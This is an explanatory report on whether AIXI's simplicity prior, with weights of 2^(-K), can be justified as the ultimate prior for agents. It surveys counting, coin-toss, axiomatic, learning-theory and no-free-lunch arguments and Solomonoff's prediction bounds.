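# Can AIXI's simplicity prior be justified as the ultimate prior for agents?

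## What is AIXI, and what is claimed for its prior?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It specifies which action the agent should take next, given any history of actions and observations. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, proposed it in 2000 by combining decision theory with a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Decision theory gives a rule for acting well when one knows the probabilities of what will happen, and Solomonoff's theory supplies probabilities for an agent that knows nothing about its world.

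Those starting probabilities, which the agent gives to hypotheses before it has any observations, are its prior. AIXI's prior favours worlds that a short computer program can generate. A world whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. The question is whether this is one workable starting point among many or the ultimate prior, the one that every agent ought to start from, whatever world it is in. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because its definition contains quantities that no program can compute, so the question is about what an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power should believe at the outset.

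### Updating on evidence

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for changing probabilities given new data. It starts from a list of hypotheses, each of which has a prior weight and gives some probability to the data. To get the new, or posterior, probabilities, one multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave the observed data, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. Hypotheses that made the data more likely gain weight relative to the others, and any hypothesis that gave the data probability zero is permanently ruled out.

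The rule requires starting weights but does not supply them. For short lists, an old answer is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal weights when nothing distinguishes the cases. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads is either one third or two thirds. With no other information, the symmetry between the two cases makes one half each the only sensible choice. The principle fails on an infinite list, because equal weights cannot add up to 1. On a continuous range, it gives different answers depending on how the same problem is written. For example, weights spread evenly over a coin's chance of heads are not spread evenly over the square root of that chance.

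Continuous priors also work poorly for general laws. Pierre-Simon Laplace started by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for the daily chance of sunrise. After n sunrises in a row, the probability of k more is then (n+1)/(n+k+1). Assuming 5,000 years of past sunrises, Laplace put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215, which looks reasonable. Yet the same formula gives only about an even chance that the sun will rise every day for another 5,000 years, and no chance that it always will. The law "the sun always rises" is a single point on a continuous range, so its prior probability is zero and no amount of evidence can raise it. Hutter argues that such special hypotheses should have positive weight from the beginning, and that extending this reasoning leads to a positive weight for every hypothesis that a program can express.

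### Programs as hypotheses

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, a device that follows a fixed, finite table of instructions to read and write symbols on a tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape holds a description of that machine, roughly as one laptop can run any software. A program is a string of bits, zeros and ones, on the input tape. The reference machine is the universal machine used to measure the lengths of programs.

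The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length ℓ(p), in bits, of the shortest program p that makes the reference machine U produce x. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there is no pattern that a shorter program could use. Bédard (2025) recounts in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that three people arrived at the measure independently: Solomonoff in 1964 while working on induction, Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 while working on information, and Gregory Chaitin in 1966 while working on randomness.

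No program can compute K for every object. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for a string, which lowers the estimate of K, but it cannot in general prove that the latest program is the shortest. K also depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, though people still dispute how much that constant matters.

In this theory, a hypothesis about the world is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next percept (each new input to the agent) based on past actions and percepts. A program can encode such a rule, so an environment ν also has a complexity K(ν), the length of the shortest program that specifies it.

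### Solomonoff's weights

Solomonoff's idea, as Hutter presents it, is to imagine a universal machine whose input tape holds the results of fair coin tosses. The chance that the tosses spell out a given program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ), since each further bit halves it. The prior probability of seeing data that begin with a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x, which is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over the programs p that print such an output. The sum counts a program only up to the point where it has printed x, so that idle extra bits do not count twice. Hutter reads this as a compromise between Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest, since every program keeps some weight but short programs get most of it.

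If every bit string counted as a program, the weights would add up to infinity. Each added bit doubles the number of strings and halves the weight of each, so the strings of each length would contribute a total of 1. Using a machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another avoids this. Bédard gives the example of the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and add up to 1. Leon Kraft proved that the total never exceeds 1 for any such set, even an infinite one.

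Applied to environments, the same scheme gives ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)). The agent's overall probability for some data x is the weighted average of what the environments give it:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

The sum runs over all environments in the class, ν(x) is the probability of x under ν, and ξ (xi) is the usual name for the mixture. For pure prediction, where the agent takes no actions, this version and the coin-tossing version agree up to a constant factor.

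This very broad class contains every environment whose probabilities are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate them from below, but without a known bound on the error. Leonid Levin widened Solomonoff's original class of computable environments to this one because a program can list the members of the wider class but not those of the original. This makes the mixture itself a member of the class.

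*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) uses the term "universal prior" for any assignment that gives every environment in the class a positive weight, with a total of at most 1. Weights of 2^(−K) are the standard member of this large family, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls them "a natural choice". Much of the work of justifying AIXI's prior is explaining why to choose these weights over the others.

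### AIXI's rule for choosing actions

In each cycle, the agent performs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, adds up the rewards to a fixed horizon. Later treatments, including *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), use a discount function to give less weight to rewards further in the future.

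An agent that knew its true environment could work out the best action by a standard calculation. It would consider every possible sequence of future actions and percepts, working backwards from the last cycle to the present. At each step it would average the future reward over the possible percepts, weighted by their probability, and pick the action with the highest average. The agent has to look ahead because rewards can come late. In the chess example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent is rewarded only when it wins a game, and it would play terribly if it maximised only its next reward.

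AIXI makes the same calculation with one substitution: the mixture ξ stands in for the unknown true environment. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a last cycle m and the history h of everything so far, the action in cycle t is

aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵐ⁻ᵗrₘ) · ξ(eₜ … eₘ | h, aₜ … aₘ)

where the sums run over the percepts eₜ to eₘ, the maxima run over the later actions, and "argmax" picks the present action that makes the whole expression largest. Bayesian updating happens inside the last factor, since conditioning on the history shifts weight towards the environments that fit it. So does curiosity, in a sense. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because an action that would reveal something useful about the environment raises the expected reward of later cycles. Everything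 in the formula except ξ is ordinary decision theory, and the prior enters only there.

### Three environments

To see how the weights work, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. The observed data have probability 1/16 under the 3-bit environment and probability 1 under the other two.

| Complexity | Starting weight | Probability of the data | Product | Posterior |
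|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/16 | 8/1024 | 0.20 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 32/1024 | 0.78 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 | 1/1024 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 41/1024, so the posteriors are 8/41, 32/41 and 1/41. The data reduce the 3-bit environment's share of the weight among the three from about 80% to about 20%. Fit and simplicity trade off against each other and can both be measured in bits. Giving the data probability 1/16 lowers an environment's weight as much as adding four bits to its program would. The 3-bit environment is therefore weighted as if it had 7 bits, two more than the 5-bit one, so its posterior is a quarter as large.

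The 5-bit and 10-bit environments both fitted the data perfectly, so the odds between them are still 32 to 1. The odds will not change as long as the two environments give the same probabilities to whatever happens.

That can affect which action an agent takes. Suppose one cycle remains and the agent has two options. The safe option gives a reward of 0.5 in all three environments, while the gamble gives 1 in the 5-bit environment and 0 in the others. Under the posteriors in the table, the gamble's expected reward is 0.78, so AIXI takes it. An agent that started with a weight of one third on each environment would have posteriors of about 0.03, 0.485 and 0.485 after the same data. Its expected reward from the gamble would be 0.485, so it would choose the safe option. The two agents have the same evidence and goal, and they choose differently only because their priors differ.

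### How strongly the advocates put it

Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which promised "strong arguments" that it is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". The 2003 paper repeats the phrase, but its body is more guarded. Its central statement, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", is a claim, not a theorem, and Hutter describes the remaining sections as an attempt to make it precise and support it. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) says that if the optimality theorems for prediction and for decisions carry over to the combined model, the result would be the first parameter-free model of an optimal rational agent for any computable environment.

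The claims about the prior itself are firmer. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) contrasts AIXI with Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open, and calls AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined". Rathmanner and Hutter write in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that one can argue Solomonoff's work has solved "the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference". The 2007 paper includes the slogan "All you need for universal prediction is Ockham, Epicurus, Bayes, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov, and Turing."

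Hutter credits the prior with solving or easing several old problems. One is Laplace's trouble with universal laws, which goes away because "the sun always rises" has a short program and therefore a respectable starting weight. Another is the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein had the theory that explained it, and it is unclear what prior a Bayesian should give a theory proposed after the data were known. Under the universal prior, the weight depends only on the length of the theory's program, regardless of when someone thinks of it. Hutter also lists drawbacks: unreliable predictions from short sequences, unspecified constants in all the results, dependence on the reference machine, and the need for crude approximations in practice.

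The most recent statement is a Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and the company's co-founder Shane Legg. They write that giving simpler environments exponentially more weight is "not an arbitrary choice" and is "mathematically motivated from first principles". They also explain that AIXI earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but not the highest reward in each environment. This optimality does not support the prior, because for any other set of weights one can define an agent that is optimal on average under those weights. They also concede that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice.

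### Four things "ultimate prior" can mean

Hutter's term "objective prior" is close to "ultimate prior". The 2007 paper defines it as a prior built on rational principles that ideally everyone without relevant extra knowledge should adopt. Agents with background knowledge y can also use the scheme. They can give y to the reference machine as an extra input and measure how complex each environment is given y, or they can treat y as the first part of their data.

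But "should adopt" can rest on different grounds, and advocates move between them. Within a page, Genewein and colleagues make three separate claims: that simple environments are more likely a priori, that the prior is a consequence of first principles, and that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under it. This report distinguishes four readings, a division of its own rather than a standard one from the literature.

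**Simple worlds really are more likely.** On this reading, the prior is a claim about how worlds come to be, and it could be false. The post *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* assumes that our history is the output of a program sampled uniformly at random and run on a universal machine, and from this alone it derives a strong tilt towards simple universes. The derivation is sound, so the claim depends on whether the assumption is true. An argument that some process selects worlds this way would support the assumption. Finding that physical laws have very short descriptions, or that simple patterns occur in nature more often than other priors predict, would support it less directly. Laws that resisted all compression would count against it. But all such evidence comes from one universe, and inferring that the universe is simple because it has looked simple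 so far is itself an inductive step that needs a prior.

**Rationality requires the prior.** On this claim, an agent that starts with a different prior makes a mistake in reasoning, even if it does well. Observations can't test this. A derivation from principles that any rational agent must accept would support the claim, and a different prior that satisfies all of those principles would refute it. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) comes closest to such a derivation. It considers an agent choosing among policies across an endless list of environments and argues from rationality principles that the agent must assign probabilities to the environments, provided that the stakes shrink towards zero far down the list. As it stands, the argument does not determine what those probabilities should be, and AIXI's weights of 2^(−K) are a choice.

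**No other prior is guaranteed to do better.** This claim is about performance and does not assume that simple worlds are common. An agent could adopt the prior as insurance, because its predictions will not go too badly wrong in any computable world. The arguments for the claim are theorems, and assessing each one requires checking which environments it covers, how it defines doing well, and how large its constants are. Hutter's result for prediction is that any other prior that a short program can approximate from below has an error bound no better than this prior's, up to an additive constant. If a rival prior had an equally good guarantee, the theorem would still hold, but the guarantee would no longer single out one prior, which would weaken the claim that this one is ultimate. A proof that the guarantee fails once the agent's actions affect what it observes would also weaken that claim.

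**The prior is a convention or a preference.** A community might adopt one prior as it adopts a unit of length, so that everyone's results are comparable. Solomonoff's 1997 remark that algorithmic probability can serve as a kind of "Gold Standard" for induction systems, which Hutter uses as an epigraph, fits this reading. Alternatively, the weights might express how much an agent cares about what happens in each possible world. The agent that declined the gamble in the example above would then have made no factual error; it would care more than AIXI does about what happens in the 10-bit world. Observations cannot settle which prior to adopt in either case. We would judge a convention by whether it is useful to the people who share it, and a preference by what the agent turns out to value on reflection. Agents with other purposes or values would therefore need a further reason to start with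 AIXI's prior.

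## Is there a reason, before any evidence, to favour simple environments?

The usual reason for favouring short programs is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) traces the best-known wording to John Punch, a Franciscan philosopher who credited it to William of Ockham in 1639, and reports that the razor's early defenders mostly gave theological grounds for it. When Legg and Hutter used the universal prior to define machine intelligence in 2007, they called following the razor "generally considered the rational and intelligent thing to do". The economists Dominitz and Manski object in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that people differ enormously over what counts as simple. They say they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments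 are more likely to be the true ones.

An agent that has observed nothing cannot justify favouring simple environments by appealing to scientists' long success with simple theories. The arguments below try to justify the preference without that evidence.

### Counting

The least demanding argument uses only arithmetic. It assumes that there are infinitely many environments, that only finitely many have descriptions of any given length, and that the environments' weights add up to at most 1. It follows that the weights must eventually fall towards zero as descriptions get longer. For example, at most a thousand environments can have a weight of a thousandth or more, since any more would push the total above 1. Every environment with a longer description than all of these must therefore weigh less than a thousandth. The same reasoning works for any other positive threshold.

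This is a real constraint, but it is much weaker than AIXI's prior, partly because it doesn't determine how fast the weights must shrink. Suppose we list the environments in order of description length, shortest first. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, but so do weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, where the nth environment gets 1/(n(n+1)). Under the halving weights, the thousandth environment starts at 2^(−1000), and the agent would need about 1,000 bits of evidence to take it seriously. Under the slower weights, it starts at about one in a million, and 20 bits would be enough.

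The proof also leaves the choice of language open. It doesn't depend on description length being a good measure of simplicity, so it works just as well for lengths in a language designed to make regular worlds hard to describe.

The argument also doesn't rank any two particular environments. If we reverse the weights of the million environments with the shortest descriptions, so that the simplest gets the weight the millionth had, the total stays the same and the weights still fall to zero further down the list. About 20 bits are enough to tell a million environments apart, so an agent could recover from this reversal with a few dozen informative observations. But the reversed block can be any finite size. If it held every environment with a description shorter than a billion bits, it would presumably include every theory that any scientist has ever proposed. The agent would then start out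 preferring the most complex of them, and could spend its whole life without collecting enough evidence to overcome that preference.

Even the premise that the probabilities add up to 1 along the list needs an assumption. Sunehag and Hutter's *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* derives it only by assuming that the stakes shrink to zero far down the list, or by adding a different assumption. Otherwise an agent's beliefs may be only "finitely additive", which allows every single environment to have probability zero while the whole infinite list has probability 1. Such an agent can treat all environments alike, so its probabilities need not fall along the list. The serious drawback is that no observation could ever convince it that it lives in any particular environment.

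### Programs written by coin tosses

Solomonoff's picture of a universal machine reading coin tosses does fix the rate at which prior weight falls with program length: the weight halves with each added bit. The picture assumes that the input bits are independent, that 0 and 1 are equally likely, and that the reference machine is the one that reads them.

The argument favours short programs without assuming a preference for them. Suppose that all 30-bit inputs are equally likely. One in 1,024 of them begins with a given 10-bit program, while only about one in a million begins with a given 20-bit program. The machine ignores whatever follows a complete program, so all the inputs that begin with the same program produce the same world. Short programs get more weight because more inputs begin with them. The most attractive feature of the argument is that treating long inputs equally leads to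 a strong tilt towards simple outputs.

If the coin-toss picture is a literal account of where worlds come from, it needs evidence of its own. If it only expresses an agent's ignorance, it is not obvious why the agent should spread its probability evenly over the bits on an imaginary tape rather than over something else. Shorter programs are also only guaranteed to be more likely if the coin is fair. With a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, a program of twenty 1s has a probability of about 12% and a program of three 0s has a probability of 0.1%, so the longer program is more than a hundred times as likely.

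The choice of machine also matters, because the coin tosses determine only how probable each input is, while the machine determines which world each input produces. One could build a universal machine that prints some intricate world after reading a single 0 but needs a thousand bits of input to print a constant world. If fair coin tosses supplied its input, the intricate world would be more probable than the constant one.

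The compromise between Epicurus and Ockham, which Rathmanner and Hutter also invoke, does not settle these choices. There is a good argument for the Epicurean half, keeping every theory that fits, because a theory that starts with zero weight can never gain any. Keeping them all also avoids a mistake that Dominitz and Manski find in Milton Friedman's advice to economists. Friedman wanted them to use simplicity to choose between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, but he did not explain why they should choose only one. The Ockham half, preferring simpler theories, is less secure. Any positive weights that decline with some measure of complexity would satisfy both maxims, including the slowly falling weights above. The maxims therefore don't justify halving the weight with each bit or using program length as the measure of complexity.

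### Four principles of behaviour

Sunehag and Hutter try to replace the coin with demands on how an agent behaves. Their agent has to guess how a binary sequence continues, given that some program on the reference machine is producing it. They state four principles:

- **Computability:** the agent makes its guess by choosing a program for the reference machine.
- **Rationality:** its choices depend consistently on the rewards at stake.
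- **Indifference:** its initial choice between programs depends only on their lengths and on the rewards.
- **Time consistency:** it does not change its choice after an observation that agrees with the program it chose, as long as the rewards stay the same.

The rationality principle concerns bets that pay a stated amount, positive or negative, for each program that might turn out to be the true one. An agent that accepts a bet must also accept any positive multiple of it, and one that accepts two bets must accept their sum. It must be willing to take a bet that cannot lose and must not refuse one that is certain to win. A theorem from functional analysis then shows that the agent chooses as if it assigned probabilities to the programs and took bets whose expected reward is positive. If its choices are also consistent over time, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule.

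An agent can satisfy all of this with any starting probabilities, as the paper acknowledges. The indifference axiom ties those probabilities to a choice of code. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this with a closed box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. One agent uses a binary code that first separates vegetables from fruit, then apples from oranges. If it is indifferent at each step, it gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the apple and the orange 1/4 each. Another agent with the same information about the box might use a three-letter alphabet, with one letter for each object. If it is indifferent between the letters, it gives each object 1/3, so the probability of a fruit is 2/3 instead of 1/2.

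The principle as they first state it also differs from the version they use. Weights proportional to 4^(−ℓ) depend only on length, just as weights of 2^(−ℓ) do, so the first version doesn't single out 2^(−ℓ). For the weight to halve with each extra bit, an agent must be indifferent about each successive bit of the code, which is the same assumption as the coin toss.

Sunehag and Hutter describe indifference as a symmetry relative to a chosen representation, and they concede that there is "still a very wide choice of representations". To narrow the choice, they admit only codes that a universal machine can read. This excludes the fruit-and-vegetable codes, which can't describe anything else, but it still leaves infinitely many machines. So the derivation strongly supports having probabilities and updating them, but it supports the particular weights much more weakly. An agent that starts with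 other weights isn't inconsistent, and nobody could exploit it with a set of bets that it was sure to lose.

### Simplicity as a strategy

One could also defend the preference for simple environments as a good strategy without claiming that they are more likely. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) discusses methods that choose the hypothesis with the shortest description, and it distinguishes sharply between using them as an effective strategy and believing that the true state of the world probably has a short description.

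Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has the best-known argument of this kind. Suppose a device emits a finite number of particles at unpredictable times, and a scientist wants to know the total. The next particle could take any length of time to appear, so the scientist can never be certain of the answer, but can use a method that eventually settles on it. Kelly's version of Occam's razor is to answer with the number of particles seen so far.

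Suppose a bolder scientist has seen two particles and answers "three", but no third particle appears for a very long time. The scientist must eventually switch to "two", because otherwise the method would never reach the truth if two were the final total. If a third particle then appears, the answer has to go back to "three". That makes two changes of mind, where a scientist following the razor would have made one. Kelly's theorem generalises this example, showing that among methods certain to reach the truth eventually, those that always prefer the simplest answer compatible with the data have the lowest worst-case number of retractions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports Kelly's claim that this efficiency gain "may be the only non-circular justification of the razor".

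The argument holds even if the true number is large, but it assumes that every effect will eventually appear, that the data contain no misleading noise, that the goal is to minimise changes of mind, and that the worst case is what matters. The last assumption is needed because, if the third particle appears promptly, the bold scientist never has to change their mind, while the cautious one does so once. The theorem also gives no reason to think that the current answer is probably correct.

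The larger difficulty for AIXI is that Kelly measures simplicity by how few effects have to appear, not by program length. In Kelly's problem, a total of 684,913 particles is therefore simpler than a total of a million. But in any ordinary programming language "a million" has the shorter program, so AIXI's prior would give that total more weight. The theorem thus supports a different ordering from the one AIXI uses. It is also about which answer to settle on, and AIXI never settles on one, since it predicts with a weighted mixture.

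A more recent theorem shows that little of this depends on simplicity if the aim is only to stop making mistakes eventually. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) proves that whenever a learner can achieve that aim for a given class of targets, it can do so by following a preference order over finite evidence. The theorem does not determine a notion of simplicity or guarantee that the learner makes as few revisions as possible. Interpreting the order as Occam's razor would take further assumptions.

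In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher at LMU Munich, instead considers a learner that uses noisy data to sort items into two kinds, such as pictures with and without a cat. From a class of possible classifiers, the learner picks the one that makes the fewest errors on a sample of labelled pictures. The learner may overfit, because a rich enough class contains some classifier that matches the sample by luck and does badly on new pictures.

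The relevant measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of items on which the class can produce every possible combination of labels. The central theorem of the field is that errors on the sample are a reliable guide to errors on new items, for every classifier in the class at once, if and only if this dimension is finite. With dimension d, a sample of m items and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, the gap between the two error rates is at most a constant times

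√((d − log δ) / m)

A class with a lower dimension gives a tighter guarantee. Sterkenburg argues that a learner should aim for such guarantees and has to keep its class simple to get them, so it should keep its class as simple as its prior knowledge allows.

The argument assumes that the items are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that a guarantee of coming close to the best classifier in the chosen class is worth having even though every classifier in that class may be poor. It does not assume that the best classifier is simple. Kelly objects to the first assumption because beliefs guide actions, and actions can change the distribution that the data came from, which is a serious limitation for a theory of agents.

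The argument also concerns the simplicity of classes, not of the hypotheses in them. A small class of very complicated classifiers has the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones. In 1978 Judea Pearl derived a link between simplicity and credibility, but noted that simplicity had been "only incidental to the analysis", since any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results. Daniel Herrmann later described an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which selects from small classes of complicated hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee. Even the VC dimension can conflict with ordinary ideas of simplicity. The sine curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite.

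AIXI's class is nothing like small, so the relevant result is the extension to large classes in the sequel, Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. Here the learner divides a large class into a sequence of simpler ones, gives each a weight w, and picks the classifier with the lowest sum of sample error and a penalty. The penalty is proportional to

√((d − log w − log δ) / m)

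If every class in the sequence contains one hypothesis, d is the same for all of them and only the weights make a difference. With weights of 2^(−K), −log w is proportional to the description length K, so the penalty rises with K. A hypothesis with a description a hundred times as long needs roughly a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee.

This comes close to justifying AIXI's weights, and the textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David presents it as a formal justification of Occam's razor. But the proof works for any weights that the learner fixes before seeing the data, and the guarantee is tighter for whichever hypotheses the learner happened to favour. The textbook itself goes on to say that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

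John Norton, another philosopher, draws a sceptical conclusion from cases like this. On his view, appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the subject, and an ordering of hypotheses is good only when it matches those facts. A preference for simplicity would then be justified only where the world is already simple in the right way, which makes the argument circular. Sterkenburg replies that some guarantees hold whatever the truth is. On infinite domains of the relevant sort, a learner that merely minimises its sample error can fail to approach the lowest possible error however much data it gets, while one that trades fit for simplicity will approach it, even if the best classifier is in none of the simple classes. That seems to answer the charge of circularity, but he adds that any way of dividing up the large class of classifiers will do. His reply therefore defends having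 some ordering, whereas justifying AIXI's prior requires defending a particular one.

### Is every prior a simplicity prior?

A more basic objection is that "favour the simple" may have no content, because the ordering can be chosen freely. For any prior, we can give each hypothesis of weight w a codeword of −log₂ w bits, rounded up. The converse of Kraft's inequality guarantees that such codewords exist and that none is the beginning of another. The hypotheses with the most weight then have the shortest descriptions, so every prior favours what is simple in some code.

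The advice to prefer simplicity rules out no prior if an agent may use any code to describe environments. Suppose an agent puts half its prior weight on one particular record of a million coin tosses. Most people would call this prior bizarre and the record about as complex as a record of that length can be. If the agent's code writes that record as the single digit 0, the agent can still truthfully report that it prefers short descriptions. The reversed priors in the counting argument are simplicity priors in the same sense.

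Advocates of AIXI require the code to come from a universal machine. This gives the advice some content, because a universal machine has a program for every computable environment, so each one gets some weight in the mixture. The mixture then gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each environment gives it, and the theorems about prediction rest on this bound. But the requirement does not exclude the bizarre agent. An ordinary universal machine remains universal if someone modifies it to print the favoured record when the first digit is 0 and otherwise run the rest of the input as a normal program.

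The charge of tautology is therefore too strong against AIXI's prior as a whole, but it holds for the prior's ranking of any finite set of hypotheses. Whether an environment is simple depends on the language used to describe it as well as on the environment. A defender has to justify the choice of language without appealing to the fact that it gives short descriptions to the environments we already expected.

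### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any general reason for preferring one way of learning to another. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a version for classification. A problem is any assignment of labels to a finite set of items, and the learner sees some of the labels and guesses the rest. If all assignments are equally likely, every learner has the same expected error rate on the labels it guesses, which is one half when there are two possible labels.

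For example, there are eight ways to label three items with 0s and 1s. Once the learner has seen two of the labels, two labellings remain, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Under equal weights they are equally likely, so no method can predict the third label better than guessing. Even with a million items, equal weights mean that the labels the learner has seen carry no information about the rest.

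Lattimore and Hutter reject the equal weights. Even if people have seen a blue sky for a thousand years, equal weights on all possible sequences of sky colours make green just as likely as blue tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter add that almost all assignments are random, in the sense that no program much shorter than the assignment itself can produce it. Giving them all equal weight, as the uniform prior does, therefore amounts to assuming that the world has almost no structure. This is a strong assumption rather than a neutral starting point, and it makes learning impossible.

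Lattimore and Hutter then prove that there is a free lunch if problems come from Solomonoff's prior. Suppose the learner knows all but a fixed number of the labels, and every label it has seen is a 1. A short program can assign 1 to everything, so the weight of that assignment stays above some fixed positive amount however many items there are. The alternatives that agree with the sample have to specify exceptions among more and more items, so their weights shrink towards zero. A learner that guesses 1 in this case, and does no worse than chance in the others, therefore has an expected error rate below one half. They call the result "unfortunately extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

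They get better results for a learner that picks the simplest assignment consistent with its sample, but only when the sample is good. In their example, the items are the sixteen four-bit strings, and each string's correct label is its first bit. The first eight strings are all labelled 0. If the learner sees only those, the simplest rule is probably that every string gets a 0, which is wrong for the other eight. If coin tosses decide which strings the learner sees, it will very likely find the right rule.

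The reply succeeds against anyone who uses the theorem to argue that all priors are equally good, but it does much less to establish the simplicity prior. The free lunch appears when the problems are drawn from the learner's own prior, and a learner with some other lopsided prior would usually do well on problems drawn from that prior too. Lattimore and Hutter say that Occam's razor justifies the choice philosophically, but this assumes the preference for simplicity that needs justifying. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, pointed out in 1999 that for every domain in which the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another in which it is less accurate.

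*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), by Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, offers a way to accept the theorems and still justify learning methods. Many good learning methods need a set of assumptions as well as data. One can prove that such a method makes good use of whatever assumptions it is given, even though no single set of assumptions suits every problem. Bayesian updating is one such method, and the prior supplies its assumptions.

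AIXI does not fit it so easily, because its advocates want a complete agent with nothing left to specify. They can say that its main assumption, that some program can express the environment, is far weaker than what ordinary learning methods assume. But that assumption determines only which environments get a positive weight. The size of each weight is a further choice, and an average over problems cannot justify that choice because taking the average already requires weights.

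## What do the prediction guarantees prove?

The best-known theorems in support of AIXI's prior are only about prediction. A predictor repeatedly gives a probability for the next bit in a sequence and then sees that bit. Its predictions don't affect the data. In this setting, a mixture of many environments predicts almost as well as the best environment in it.

### Dominance

The mixture ξ is a weighted sum in which no term is negative, so it is at least as large as any one of its terms:

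ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x)

The mixture has a property called dominance: for every environment ν in the class and all data x, it gives x at least w(ν) times the probability that ν gives x, where w(ν) is the weight of ν. If an environment with a weight of 1/1000 gives the data a probability of 1/2, the mixture gives them at least 1/2000, whatever the other environments predict.

Turning this into a guarantee requires a way to score predictions. Log loss is a penalty of −log₂ p bits for a predictor that gave probability p to what happened. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/8 costs three bits, and being certain of the right answer costs nothing. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, and logarithms turn products into sums. A predictor's total log loss on x is therefore −log₂ of the probability it gave to x as a whole. Taking −log₂ of both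 sides of the dominance inequality gives

loss of ξ on x ≤ loss of ν on x − log₂ w(ν)

The mixture's regret is its extra loss compared with ν, and it never exceeds minus the log of ν's starting weight. Under the universal prior that weight is 2^(−K(ν)), so the limit is K(ν) bits. If ν has a 100-bit program, the mixture never loses more than 100 bits beyond what ν loses. After a million observations, the regret averages at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction.

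The bound holds on every possible sequence, whether or not the hypothesis is true. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) therefore treats the bound as a comparison between predictors. Every computable predictor corresponds to some environment in the class, so if any computable predictor has a low loss on the data, the mixture does too.

The bound limits the total loss but not its timing. Hutter calculates that after n sunrises in a row, the universal predictor assigns a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, to the sun not rising the next day. The number 2^20 has a short program, so K(2^20) is small, and the predictor assigns a higher probability to a day without sunrise after 2^20 sunrises than after a typical number of similar size. Hutter admits that this looks odd. But these probabilities have a finite sum over all days, so they can't be large very often.

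### Solomonoff's bound on squared error

Solomonoff's own bound, from 1978, assumes that an environment μ in the class generates the data, and it limits how far the mixture's probabilities are from the true ones. The regret is at most K(μ) bits on every sequence, so its average over the sequences that μ generates is at most K(μ) bits too. This average is the sum of one expected contribution from each prediction. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, a gap of d between the predicted and the true probability of a 1 contributes at least 2d²/ln 2 bits. Therefore

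expected sum of d² over all predictions ≤ (ln 2)/2 · K(μ)

The factor (ln 2)/2 is about 0.35, so for a 100-bit environment the squared gaps add up to at most about 35 over an infinite future. Each prediction that misses the true probability by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such misses is below 3,500. The gaps also shrink to zero with probability 1, because otherwise the sum would be infinite.

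Hutter extends the guarantee to guesses that each incur a loss between 0 and 1. If someone who knew the true 100-bit environment would expect a total loss of a million, a predictor using the mixture expects at most about 2.4% more. This again requires that the guesses do not affect the data, a condition that fails once an agent acts on its world.

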